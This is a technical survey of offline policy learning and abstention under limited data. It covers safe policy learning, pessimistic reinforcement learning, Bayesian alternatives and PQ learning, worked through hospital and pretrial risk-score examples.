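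An exact Bayesian calculation would avoid this mistake, because uncertainty about the unused weights would stay as large as it was before any data arrived. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, give formulas for the simplest case, a recovery rate with no other features. If every rate is equally likely at first and s of N patients recover, the estimate is (s + 1)/(N + 2). For the drug in group A, this is 31/42, or 74%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. In group B it is 50%, with a standard deviation of 29 points that comes entirely from the starting assumption. If the starting assumption added nothing to the patient counts and the only patient recovered, the estimate would be 100%, with a standard deviation of zero.

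Grefsrud and colleagues then tested six methods on three artificial classification datasets. All six were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that outcomes given a 70% probability happened about 70% of the time. But none of the four neural methods, which included dropout, consistently became uncertain away from the training data. Overall calibration scores do not reveal this problem, because most test cases resemble the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from these three datasets.

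Other tests have had mixed results. In a benchmark in *probly* (2026), ensembles of separately trained networks detected unfamiliar images better than a single network did. "Evidential" networks, which output their own uncertainty, were among the worst. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) describes a test of models of turbulent flow that were trained without part of the input range. The uncertainty from dropout simply rose with distance from the training data, but the largest errors were not at the most distant point. An ensemble's uncertainty matched the errors better but was too low at the edge of the data. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose smoothness the analyst sets in advance, did best.

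A network's uncertainty can also track its errors well. *Active operator learning with predictive uncertainty quantification for partial differential equations* (2025) tested a network on some problems with finer detail than its training data and some with coarser detail. Its errors and uncertainty both rose on the finer problems and stayed low on the coarser ones, which were easier.

These results support using such scores to decide which cases an expert should see first, but they do not guarantee that there is any evidence about a case below the threshold. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that no uncertainty estimate added to a trained network can work in general, because what the data determine depends on the assumptions about possible outcomes. For example, the records do not determine group B's recovery rate with the drug without an assumption about how the effect carries over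 from group A. On this view, a system should state its assumptions and then work out which questions remain open.

### Taking the worst case over models that fit

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) does this for existing rules that are deterministic. If a hospital gives a drug to everyone with a severity score of at least 3 and to nobody else, every propensity is 0 or 1, so overlap fails everywhere and inverse propensity weighting cannot evaluate any change to the rule.

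Their method starts with a set of outcome models that the analyst considers possible, and keeps those that match the recorded outcomes under the existing rule. Let M be the models that remain and V(π, m) the value of policy π if model m is true. The new policy is the π that maximises

min V(π, m) over all m in M.

The records determine the value of the existing rule, so it is the same under every model in M. If the true model is in M, any policy with a higher worst-case value is therefore better than the existing rule. If no policy has a higher worst-case value, the method keeps the existing rule.

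Without assumptions about outcomes, the bounds on the unknown values are as wide as Manski's. One way to narrow them is to assume a limit on how much the recovery rate can change from one severity score to the next. In the invented example below, the limit is 5 percentage points with the drug and 15 without it. The recorded recovery rate with the drug is 70% at a score of 3, so the rate at a score of 2 must be between 65% and 75%.

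| Score | Existing rule | Recorded recovery | Possible recovery with the other option | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No drug | 80% | 55–85% | No drug |
| 1 | No drug | 65% | 60–80% | No drug |
| 2 | No drug | 50% | 65–75% | Drug |
| 3 | Drug | 70% | 35–65% | Drug |
| 4 | Drug | 66% | 20–80% | Drug |
| 5 | Drug | 62% | 5–95% | Drug |

At a score of 2, even the lowest possible recovery rate with the drug is above the recorded 50%, so the new rule gives the drug. At a score of 1, the drug might lower recovery from 65% to 60%, so the rule stays the same. The ranges of possible rates widen with distance from the boundary between treated and untreated scores, which makes changes harder to justify.

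The result depends on the assumed limits. If the recovery rate with the drug could change by 25 percentage points for each one-point change in score, the worst-case rate at a score of 2 would be 45%, and the method would keep the existing rule. No patient with a score below 3 has taken the drug, so the records cannot show which limit is right.

Ben-Michael and colleagues give a similar example in which treatment always helps but the existing rule treats only people at level 10 or above. Their method lowers the threshold to 4, which improves average outcomes by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for treating everyone.

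With a finite sample, even the recorded rates are uncertain, so the method enlarges M until it contains all the right models with a chosen probability. The formal guarantee still allows the new policy to be somewhat worse than the old one. If outcomes are worth between 0 and 1, one term in this allowance is 14·√(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of cases and δ is the extra probability of failure. With 1,891 cases and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 0.56, more than half the full range of outcome values.

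### Pre-trial risk scores in Dane County

Those 1,891 cases come from an experiment with one judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who decided whom to release before trial. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for factors such as a pending charge or an earlier violent conviction, and flags arrestees with at least 4 points as at elevated risk of a new violent offence. The experimenters randomly chose 948 cases in which to show the judge the assessment. They did not randomise the flag, which always followed the 4-point cutoff, so the data include no flagged arrestees with 3 points or unflagged arrestees with 4.

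Ben-Michael and colleagues first looked for a better threshold. They used the randomisation to estimate how the assessment affected violent offences at each point total, and limited how much this effect could change from one total to the next. They set each limit at three times the largest jump between neighbouring estimates, which gave 4.7 percentage points for arrestees without a flag and 130 for those with one. The second limit is so loose that the data provide almost no information about flagging people with fewer than 4 points.

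They gave each flag a weight of 1, to represent the harm of detention to arrestees and public finances, and varied the weight of a violent offence. When an offence has a weight between 1 and 11, the method raises the threshold from 4 to 6, which removes 95% of flags. Above 11, the threshold stays at 4. The switch at 11 implies that each flag removed would lead to an average of about 0.09 additional offences in the worst case.

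The more lenient rule thus depends on the assumed cost of a flag, since the data do not show that flags are useless. When Ben-Michael and colleagues instead assigned the cost to the judge's decision to require cash bail, they found no change that was safe at any positive confidence level. The assessment had little effect on the judge's decisions or on what arrestees did, so the data contained little information about either.

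Their other attempts also mostly kept the existing rules. They tried changing the points for each risk factor, assuming that the factors' effects add up. At 80% confidence, the method kept the original points once they treated an offence as at least five times as bad as a flag. A more flexible model allowed pairs of factors to interact, but only 28 cases had a combination of factors for which the data could determine the effects both with and without a flag. The method also kept the existing table for recommending bail or release, unless they ignored sampling error or treated an offence and bail as equally bad.

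### Limiting the risk to subgroups

The guarantee, like the test by Thomas and colleagues, covers only the average outcome. In the severity example, the new rule is also safe at each score, because the method could choose an action for each score separately. If the method may choose only among simple rules, it can accept losses in one group in exchange for gains in another. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, limit such losses. Their risk measure is the share of the population in groups that do worse under the new policy than under the old one. A policy that adds 4 to the outcome for half the population and subtracts 2 for the other half has the same average gain as one that adds 1 for everybody, but its risk is 50% instead of zero.

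The true effects are unknown, so Jia and colleagues update a prior distribution with the data and draw many possible effects for each group. For each change to the existing rule, they calculate the share of draws in which it harms the group. They then choose the policy with the highest expected value among those for which this share, averaged over the population, is at most ε.

In one of their examples, treatment has an expected effect of 10 (standard deviation 10) in the first group and 1 (standard deviation about 0.3) in the second. The probability of harm is 16% in the first group and below 0.1% in the second. If the groups are equally large and ε is 5%, the policy treats only the second group, because treating the first would add 8 percentage points to the average risk. In the four runs for groups A and B, the drug harmed group B in one run and group A in none. Unlike the variance threshold,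 the probability of harm would not penalise a group whose estimated effects were all positive but far apart.

Because the limit applies to an average, it protects small groups less. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, a change with a 45% probability of harming that group adds only 4.5 percentage points to the average, so a 5% limit could still allow it.

The probabilities also depend on the prior wherever overlap fails. In a simulation with 200 cases and a deterministic existing rule, Jia and colleagues varied how smoothly the prior allowed effects to change. Smoother priors made the method extrapolate further, which harmed more groups and generally lowered the average outcome. In a separate simulation with overlap and scarce data, a limit of around 5% gave better average outcomes than no limit because it stopped the policy from reacting to noise.

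The method was applied to a Vietnam War system that rated the security of 1,954 regions and that the US Air Force used when choosing targets. The learned version rated most regions as more secure than the original had, and gave less weight to military factors. These conclusions also rely on extrapolation because the original ratings followed fixed tables, and nobody can test them with a new trial.

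### When the existing rule is bad

These methods protect people from changes that would make them worse off, but they can also keep a harmful rule in place. Suppose 20% of patients in group B recover now, and 90% would recover with the drug. Without an assumption that links group B to group A, the worst case for the drug is that nobody recovers. The safe policy therefore leaves everyone in group B untreated, and 70 fewer patients in every 100 recover than would with the drug.

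Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best policy is at most the width of the range that the assumptions allow, multiplied by the value of a good outcome. With no assumptions, the width is 1 and the bound is uninformative. Stronger assumptions narrow the range, but the safety guarantee fails if they are false.

They mention a less conservative criterion, which minimises the largest possible loss compared with the best policy. In group B, withholding the drug could lose up to 80 points, if it would cure everyone, while giving it could lose at most 20, if it would cure nobody. This criterion therefore favours giving the drug, whereas the safe policy withheld it because of the same lack of evidence. If doctors had avoided the drug because it is dangerous for these patients, giving it would be a serious mistake.

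Referring group B to an expert, as Jesson and colleagues propose, may not change the outcome either, because the expert may be one of the doctors who never prescribe the drug. But the expert at least learns from the referral that the system has no basis for a recommendation, while the safe policy keeps the old rule without any such notice.

A hospital that had good reason to think the drug was safe could give it to a random 5% of group B to collect data instead of relying on assumptions. After 1,000 patients, it would have about 50 outcomes with the drug, enough to estimate the recovery rate with a standard error of at most 7 percentage points.

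## The theory of pessimism and how it differs from abstention, 2020 to 2025

CQL and MOReL did well on benchmarks by penalizing actions without data. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, pointed out that existing theory mostly failed to explain such results because it assumed that the records covered every state and action well. They and others proved that a pessimistic rule only needs the records to cover one good policy. Pessimism differs most from abstention when the records cover no good policy, a case the proofs also address.

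### A lower limit for each action

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, begin with a single choice among K actions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. If action a has N(a) records with an average reward of r̂(a), its lower limit is r̂(a) − b(a), with the penalty

b(a) = √(log(2K/δ) / (2N(a))),

where δ is a small probability of error. The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. An action without records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. The rule chooses the action with the highest lower limit.

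Choosing the action with the highest average instead can fail badly. In their example, one action always pays 0.5, and each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If there are ten of these inferior actions, with one record each, there is a 94% chance that at least one paid 1 and so has the highest average. If the good action has 990 records and δ is 0.05, its lower limit is about 0.44, compared with about −0.74 for an action whose single record is a 1.

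This can also happen with larger datasets. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for every dataset size from 500 records up, there is a problem in which each record has at least a 91% chance of showing the best action, yet choosing the action with the highest average reward in the data has an expected loss of almost 0.3.

The guarantee for the lower-limit rule has a short proof. Assume that every average is within its penalty of the true value, and write a\* for the best action and â for the chosen one. The true reward of â is at least its lower limit, which is at least the lower limit of a\*, because the rule picked the highest. The lower limit of a\* is at most 2b(a\*) below its true reward, since the average may be too low by b(a\*) and the rule then subtracts b(a\*) again. Therefore

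r(a\*) − r(â) ≤ 2b(a\*).

The penalties of the other actions have dropped out. For the rule that picks the action with the highest average, the same reasoning gives a bound of b(a\*) + b(â), which is large whenever the chosen action has few records. Guaranteeing a small bound in advance would require plenty of records for every action, because chance could give any of them the highest average.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) make this argument about whole policies in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. Without pessimism, guaranteeing near-optimal performance may require data that are informative about every policy. They recommend the policy that does best in the worst possible world. Their experiments on a grid problem and four miniature Atari games support the theory.

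### From one decision to a sequence

Jin and colleagues extend the rule to sequences of H decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts with the last decision and works backwards. At each step it does the following:

1. Estimate the value of each action as its reward plus the value of the next state, which the algorithm has already computed.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s, a).
3. Raise negative results to zero, and cap the rest at the number of steps left.
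4. Choose the action with the highest result, and pass this value back to the previous step.

The penalty must be large enough that, with a stated probability, every estimate in step 1 is within Γ of its correct value.

In the ward example, sending a patient home has an expected reward of 0.5, 40% of admitted patients recover without the drug, and a network predicts that 90% would recover with it. If the penalty is 0.1 for each recorded option and 1 for the untested drug, and we leave out discounting, as Jin and colleagues do, then on the ward the drug scores 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which step 3 raises to 0, and withholding it scores 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. At the first visit, admission scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and sending the patient home scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The policy therefore sends patients home, which is right if only 10% would recover with the drug.

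Jin and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best policy is at most

2 · E[Γ(s₁, a₁) + … + Γ(s_H, a_H)],

where the states and actions are those the best policy would encounter. If sending patients home is best, only its own penalty counts and the loss is at most 0.2. The drug's penalty of 1 doesn't matter. But suppose the network was right and 90% would recover with the drug. The best policy then admits patients and treats them, so the bound is 2 × (0.1 + 1) = 2.2, more than any policy could lose. The pessimistic policy still sends everyone home and loses 0.4.

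The proof splits the loss into three parts. The first two are sums of estimation errors, one along the learned policy's path and the other along the best policy's path. The third comes from not choosing the action with the highest estimate, and it is never positive because the algorithm always chooses that action.

The first part causes the problem in ordinary methods, because the algorithm selects its path using the same records that contain the errors and so tends to go through overestimated actions. Jin and colleagues call this "spurious correlation". Subtracting Γ removes the overestimates, so the first part can no longer add to the loss. The second part is at most 2Γ per step, and the best policy's path does not depend on errors in the records. For a class of linear problems, they also prove that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than factors that grow with the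 number of features and steps.

The theorem does not require any particular past policy, and doctors may even have changed their habits as results came in. But the rewards and next states in the records must follow the same process that will apply under the new policy, so the theorem still relies on unconfoundedness.

*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) describes a simple penalty for sequences, proportional to H/√n for a state-action pair with n records. A pair with no records gets the same penalty as a pair with one. This makes little difference for ranking actions, but it might matter for deciding whom to refer, since one record at least shows that somebody once thought the action acceptable.

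### When a model makes an untried action look familiar

With many states, the algorithm can't count records for each pair and needs a model. In the linear version by Jin and colleagues, a list of numbers φ describes each state-action pair, and the penalty is

Γ = β · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where β is a constant and Λ adds up φφᵀ over the records, plus a small constant term. The penalty is small if a combination of well-recorded pairs reproduces φ, much as in the span test of Li and colleagues.

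Suppose φ has three entries, for group A, group B and the drug. A group B patient on the drug has the vector (0, 1, 1). This equals the vector for an untreated patient from B, plus that for a treated patient from A, minus that for an untreated patient from A, and the hospital has records of all three. Ignoring the small constant, the model treats the drug in group B as if the hospital had about 19 records of it, although nobody in the group ever took it.

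The predicted recovery rate is 35%, the same as under the additive model earlier. With Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, the lower limit is 7% for the drug and 8% for no treatment, so the pessimistic policy leaves group B untreated. With twice as many records in the same proportions, the limits rise to 15% and 11%, and the policy gives everyone in group B a drug that hasn't been tested in that group. The penalty accounts for sampling error within the model but not for the chance that the drug works differently in group B.

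### How much the records must cover

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by a number C\*. For each state-action pair, they divide how often the best policy would produce the pair by how often it occurs in the records, and C\* is the largest of these ratios. Suppose groups A and B each make up half of the records and half of new patients, and the drug was given to 40% of group A and no one in group B. If the drug is best in A and no treatment is best in B, the ratios are 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and 0.5/0.5 = 1, so C\* is 2.5. If the drug is also best in B, the second ratio has a denominator of zero and C\* is infinite.

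The hospital can't tell from its records which case it is in, because C\* depends on the best policy. But Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that, for a single context, the rule does nearly as well as any action with good coverage, even one that isn't the best. In group B, the rule therefore does about as well as no treatment.

Counting pairs instead of whole sequences also makes coverage much easier to achieve. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes a problem with one state and two actions, in which the past policy chose at random. A policy that always takes the first action needs records of that action, which make up half the data. Methods that weight entire sequences, like the one by Thomas and colleagues, would need far more records.

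For one context, the loss under the lower-limit rule shrinks roughly in proportion to √(C\*/N), where N is now the total number of records. No method can do much better in the worst case when C\* is at least 2. When C\* is below 2, the best action accounts for more than half of the records, and copying the most common action works better. Copying fails in group A if the drug is better there, because most patients went untreated. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no choice of δ makes the lower-limit rule optimal for both ranges of C\*.

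With S contexts, the loss is roughly

√(S(C\* − 1)/N) + S/N,

apart from logarithmic factors. The second term comes from contexts in which the records never show the best action. If there are 1,000 equally common contexts and 1,000 records, about 37% of the contexts do not appear at all, even if the doctors always chose well. These gaps fill up as records accumulate, so they hardly affect the long-run average. But a patient who arrives today in one of those contexts gets an arbitrary action.

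### Three responses to the three groups

For the hospital example, we use a separate one-sided 95% limit for each option. The penalty is √(3.0/(2N)), slightly smaller than the one Rashidinejad and colleagues use. The extrapolating policy below assumes that the drug adds 15 percentage points in every group. The abstaining policy has a fallback worth 0.30 after subtracting any loss from using it.

| Group | Lower limit, drug | Lower limit, no drug | Extrapolation | Pessimism | Abstention |
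|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.44 | Drug | Drug | Drug |
| B | 0 | 0.08 | Drug | No drug | Refer |
| C | 0 | 0 | Drug | Tie | Refer |

All three policies give the drug to group A, where the records cover both options.

In group B, pessimism continues with care that fails 80% of the time. The outcome of extrapolation depends on whether the model's prediction is right. If the drug would cure 90% of these patients, extrapolation produces 70 more recoveries per 100 than pessimism, and if it would cure 10%, it produces 10 fewer. Referral yields 30 recoveries per 100 in either case, assuming the fallback's value is correct for this group.

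In group C, Rashidinejad and colleagues' formula allows either option, so a program might recommend whichever comes first in its list to everyone in the group. A doctor who sees only the recommendation can't distinguish it from the well-supported one in group A.

### How the fallback changes the answer

The abstaining policy in the table acts only if its highest lower limit is at least v, which is the average reward under the fallback minus the penalty for using it. Its decisions depend on v as follows.

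| Value of the fallback, v | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Drug | No drug | Refer |
| 0.30 | Drug | Refer | Refer |
| 0.60 | Refer | Refer | Refer |

Seen this way, abstention is one more action with a known value, and the rule is pessimism applied to a longer list of actions. With v = 0.05, the two policies agree except in group C. If the fallback is worth nothing, they also agree in group C, because referring the patient is then one of the tied actions. If the fallback is the hospital's current practice, they also lead to the same treatment in group B.

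Comparing a known value with a lower limit favours the fallback. In the earlier case where a delay lowers recovery in group B to 10%, v is 0.10. The policy still refers these patients because the lower limit, 0.08, is below 0.10. The limit is low because there are only 100 records. With 1,000 records and the same recovery rate, it would rise to 0.16 and the policy would no longer refer them.

A similar problem arises in group A, where 66% of patients recover under current practice. If the hospital treats 0.66 as the known value of its fallback, the policy refers everyone in the group, and most of them go without a drug that appears to help. If the hospital instead calculates a lower limit for current practice from the same 100 patients, the limit is 0.54, slightly below the drug's 0.56, so the policy chooses the drug. A fallback value estimated from records needs the same penalty as the value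 of any other option.

Nobody has records for group C from which to calculate v, so the referral in the table depends entirely on the hospital's belief that a doctor will do better than an arbitrary choice.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In sequences, pessimism also discourages actions that might later take the policy outside the data. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests how much of a policy's performance comes from this effect alone. It replaces the rewards in D4RL datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1, then scores the trained policies by the true rewards. ATAC, in the table below, is an algorithm with a proven form of pessimism.

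| Robot and records | Method | Score in the records | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | ATAC | 44 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, medium quality | CQL | 44 | 85 | 55 | 37 | 89 |
| Hopper, many past policies | ATAC | 15 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Walker, medium quality | ATAC | 62 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Walker, medium quality | CQL | 62 | 81 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
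| Cheetah, medium quality | ATAC | 41 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |

On the first dataset, ATAC did better with any of the wrong rewards than with the right ones because of how Hopper runs end. A run stops when the robot falls, so the robots that stayed upright had the longest runs and the highest scores. For the tests with wrong rewards, the experimenters deleted the falls from the data. A policy that is about to fall is therefore about to leave the data, which pessimism treats as the worst outcome. Runs in the dataset lasted 457 steps on average, while the policy trained with all rewards set to zero lasted almost the full 1,000.

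The simulated cheetah's runs never end early, so every recorded run has the same length. With the wrong rewards, ATAC did little more than imitate the recorded runs. When many different past policies had produced the Hopper data, there were many ways to stay within it, and the true rewards mattered more.

A theorem in the paper shows that, with enough pessimism, the learned policy approximately maximises the rewards it was given, subject to staying within the support of the data. If every policy that stays within the support is good, the rewards hardly matter. The paper calls such data positively biased. Data from an expert who always acts optimally are an extreme case, because the only way to stay within their support is to act as the expert did.

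The experimenters still used the true rewards to tune these policies. For each dataset and kind of reward, they tried up to four settings of each algorithm's pessimism and kept the one with the best true score, which someone with only the wrong rewards could not have done. For ATAC on the first Hopper dataset, they selected a setting of 10 with true rewards, 100 with zero rewards and 1 with negated rewards.

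The results also make benchmark scores for offline methods harder to interpret. A high score on Hopper, for example, may show that a policy stayed upright, not that the algorithm learned from the rewards. The paper proposes training on wrong rewards as a control.

### Whether staying near the data is safe

According to the same theorem, if the records contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic policy will rarely visit an unsafe state. Nobody has to label dangers or add a safety rule. This would be useful in medicine, where causing harm to collect examples of it is unethical.

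The experimenters tested the idea on 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks. They deleted every recorded step that incurred a safety cost, then trained two related pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, on the remaining data. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks and PSPI on 6. The best specialised safety method for each task, which used all the data and was given the limit, stayed within it on 7. On two tasks in which a car drives in circles, both pessimistic algorithms incurred more than five times the permitted cost, although their training data contained no unsafe steps. The experimenters again chose the best settings after seeing the results, so these figures are probably optimistic.

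Deleting unsafe steps doesn't guarantee that a policy can avoid them. A car may reach a recorded state at a speed that makes every continuation unsafe. The theorem rules this out by assuming that a safe policy exists within the support, but it doesn't address how hard that policy is to find.

Staying near the data can also be the wrong goal. If a hospital's records stop when a patient dies or goes home, and the software treats both as leaving the data, a pessimistic policy would favour treatments that keep patients in hospital. The researchers avoided this kind of problem in a set of robot-arm tasks by marking success as a state in which the robot can remain forever. They note that without such marks, successful and failed runs in those tasks have the same length and the helpful bias generally disappears. They also warn that pessimism can preserve social biases in the records, and that changing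 the rewards may not remove them.

None of this covers a patient from group C. The theorem assumes that the policy starts within the data, and it limits the chance that the policy leaves. A pessimistic policy that starts outside the data has no recorded path to follow.

### The case for trying the unknown action

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, argue that pessimism is too cautious. A fully pessimistic method, such as that of Ben-Michael and colleagues, maximises a policy's value under the worst model that fits the records. Ni and colleagues instead maximise its average value across models, weighting each by its probability given the records. Their policy also uses what has happened since it started to adjust its later actions.

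Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-armed slot machine. The first arm pays 1 in half of the rounds, and all the records are of this arm. They train several reward models on the records, which disagree about ten times as much on the second arm as on the first. The policy then plays 100 rounds. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, it always plays the first arm. Without a penalty, it tries the second arm for a few rounds and then settles on the one that seems better.

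Suppose the policy tries the second arm ten times. Over the 100 rounds, it earns about 90 if that arm pays 90% of the time and about 46 if it pays 10%, while the pessimistic policy earns about 50 in either case. The trial loses 4 in the bad case and gains 40 in the good one, because the policy can act on what it learns for another 90 rounds. Ni and colleagues find the same pattern in their experiments and prove that averaging beats pessimism by a definite margin in problems of this type.

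In group B, this approach would give patients the drug. Grefsrud and colleagues start by assuming that every recovery rate is equally likely, which leads to an estimate of 50% with the drug and about 21% without it. If the first three patients on the drug fail to recover, the estimate for the drug falls to 20%, and a policy that considers only the next patient goes back to no treatment. The decision to try the drug depends entirely on the starting assumption. A doctor who knows why nobody prescribed the drug to these patients might start from a much lower estimate.

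Applying the idea to robots is harder because the policy has to train in learned models, and errors can build up over a simulated run, so researchers usually keep these runs short. But a short run ends with an estimate of all future rewards, which tends to be too high without a penalty. Long runs reduce the estimate's influence. With a discount factor of 0.99, its weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and less than 0.01 after 500.

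NEUBAY, the algorithm by Ni and colleagues, often simulates 64 to 512 steps and ends a run early when its models disagree too much. MOReL also stops at that point but assigns a penalty, whereas NEUBAY uses its ordinary estimate of future rewards. Versions of NEUBAY with short runs failed because they severely overestimated values.

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets from D4RL and NeoRL, a second benchmark collection. They report that it performed about as well as the leading conservative methods overall and set new records on 7 datasets. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. This fits the slot-machine example, since pessimism loses most when the records contain few good actions. The results are evidence against always using pessimism, but they don't show that averaging is better everywhere.

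### Errors that cannot be undone

The policy in the slot-machine example can always return to the first arm, but in medicine there may be no second try. Jiang and Xie give this as a reason to learn from records, because algorithms that experiment make poor decisions early on. Those decisions are harmless in a simulator but can have serious consequences for patients. In D4RL, for example, a simulated robot's fall only lowers its score, and the next run starts with the robot standing.

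Averaging can favour an experiment even when it takes the danger into account. Suppose the second arm either pays 0.9 every round or breaks the machine at the first pull, so that neither arm pays again. If the chance of a break is 40%, trying the arm has an expected total of 0.6 × 90 = 54, against 50 for the first arm. The policy tries it and ends up with nothing four times out of ten. The designers could prevent this by assigning a large negative score to breaking the machine, but they would have to know that it can break and decide how bad that would be.

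Ni and colleagues specify in advance which events end a run, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn by experiment that a fall does. Nobody can give a hospital a list of such events for an untested drug. If the models' training data contains no fatal reactions, they may all predict that the drug is harmless.

Treating patients also differs from playing rounds of a game because the person who takes the risk may not be the one who benefits. The first group B patient to receive the drug provides information that can improve later patients' treatment, but she doesn't benefit from it if she dies. Clinical trials deal with this conflict by asking for consent and setting rules for stopping early, but the average that the Bayesian policy maximises includes neither.

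Refusing to experiment can also have irreversible consequences. If the illness in group B kills everyone who doesn't recover from it, about 80 of 100 untreated patients will die.

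## Stopping or asking for help in unfamiliar situations, 2020 to 2026

The guarantees for pessimism assume that a policy starts in situations that its training data covers. A hospital about to use a policy on new patients can't count on this, but it often knows their ages and test results before it knows their outcomes. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) showed that a classifier can use such unlabelled cases to decide where to abstain, however different they are from the training data.

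### Few errors on new cases, few rejections of old ones

In the task that Goldwasser and colleagues call PQ learning, the learner receives n labelled examples from a distribution P and n unlabelled ones from another distribution Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will make predictions. Two probabilities have to be small: that a new case from Q lies in S and h gets it wrong, and that a case from P lies outside S.

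The limit on rejections applies to P because no algorithm can guarantee few rejections under Q. If all the new patients are unlike the old ones, the classifier may have to reject everyone. But the rejection rate under Q is at most the rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of cases. For example, if the classifier rejects 2% of cases from P, and 10% of new patients are of a kind missing from the records while the rest resemble the old ones, it rejects at most 12% of new patients.

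The algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that a function f from a known class determines every label, old and new. It works as follows:

1. Fit h to the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with h on every labelled example but disagrees with it on as many of the unlabelled examples in S as possible. At first, S contains every input.
3. If the rival disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the unlabelled examples, remove from S every input on which it disagrees with h, and repeat step 2. Otherwise stop.

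Suppose a drug harms patients only if a blood measurement falls within one unknown range, and none of the 1,000 patients in the records was harmed. The classifier h predicts that the drug is harmless for everyone, but the harmful range could lie in any gap between two recorded values. At a new hospital, 120 of 1,000 patients have values in the same gap, and no other gap contains more than 30. The first rival classifier places the harmful range in the gap with 120 patients, so Rejectron rejects the patients in that gap. The next rival can disagree with h on at most 30 patients, or 3%, which is below the threshold of ε = 5%, so the algorithm stops. The drug can harm at most 30 of the accepted patients, because the harmful range has to fit inside a single gap.

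The general proof follows the same reasoning. The true function f fits all the labels, so it is one of the available rivals. If h and f disagreed on more than ε of the unlabelled examples in S, step 2 would find a rival that disagrees at least as often, and the algorithm would continue. Each round removes more than ε of the unlabelled examples, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Because the resulting rule is built from so few rivals and removes no labelled examples, it will probably remove almost no future cases from P.

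### Why the new cases are necessary

Without data from the new hospital, nobody would know which gap matters. Rejecting every patient whose value falls in a gap would exclude almost everyone, even at the old hospital, because few people have exactly the same value as someone in the records. Accepting them all could be disastrous if the new patients all had values in the harmful range.

An adversary can exploit this weakness. A spammer who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can send it thousands of times, and any method that chooses S in advance will accept every copy. Goldwasser and colleagues imitated this attack by finding handwritten letters that a classifier misread and repeating them many times in the test data. In another experiment, they added capital letters to the test data of a classifier trained only on lower-case ones. In both experiments, they used a variant of the algorithm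 that ignores labels and looks for pairs of functions that agree on the training examples but disagree on many test examples. It achieved high accuracy and rejected most of the adversarial or capital letters, although it can reject more than necessary.

The bounds are loose without a lot of data. They depend on the VC dimension d, a measure of a class's flexibility, which is 2 for ranges of a single measurement. With 10,000 examples of each kind and 95% confidence, the theorem limits rejections under P to 13% and errors under Q to 26%. With a million of each, the limits are 1.5% and 3%. For some classes, no learner can make the sum of errors and rejections shrink faster than √(d/n), so halving the sum takes four times as much data.

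The algorithm is also sensitive to noise. If even the best function in the class is wrong on a fraction η of cases, no algorithm can guarantee errors and rejections below the order of √η. When η is 1%, this limit is about 10%, up to a constant factor. Because recovery is partly random, the theory is better suited to predicting what an expert would do than to predicting whether a patient will recover.

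The error limit is also only an average, so all 30 patients in an accepted gap could be harmed while the average stays within the limit. The method can also reject some groups more often than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using it where training data underrepresents some people, as with face classifiers trained mostly on light-skinned faces, and recommend collecting more diverse data.

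### A price for abstaining

Kalai and Kanade, whose method charges a fixed penalty α for each abstention, obtained a tighter bound. For classification, their expected loss is at most

α · (total variation distance) + 2d · log₂(3n)/n.

With d = 2 and n = 10,000, the second term is only 0.6%. Minimising the total loss on the new cases, without a separate limit on rejections under P, avoids the slower √(d/n) rate.

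In the blood example, suppose α is 0.2 and ten other gaps contain 30 patients each. The method abstains with 75% probability on each of the 120 patients in the largest gap. Its worst-case expected loss is 90 × 0.2 + 30 = 48, compared with 120 × 0.2 + 30 = 54 if it abstained on all 120. But abstaining at random gives the drug to about 30 of these patients and sends about 90 to a doctor, although nothing distinguishes the two groups. A hospital might therefore prefer to abstain on all 120 and accept the slightly higher loss.

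### Faster algorithms

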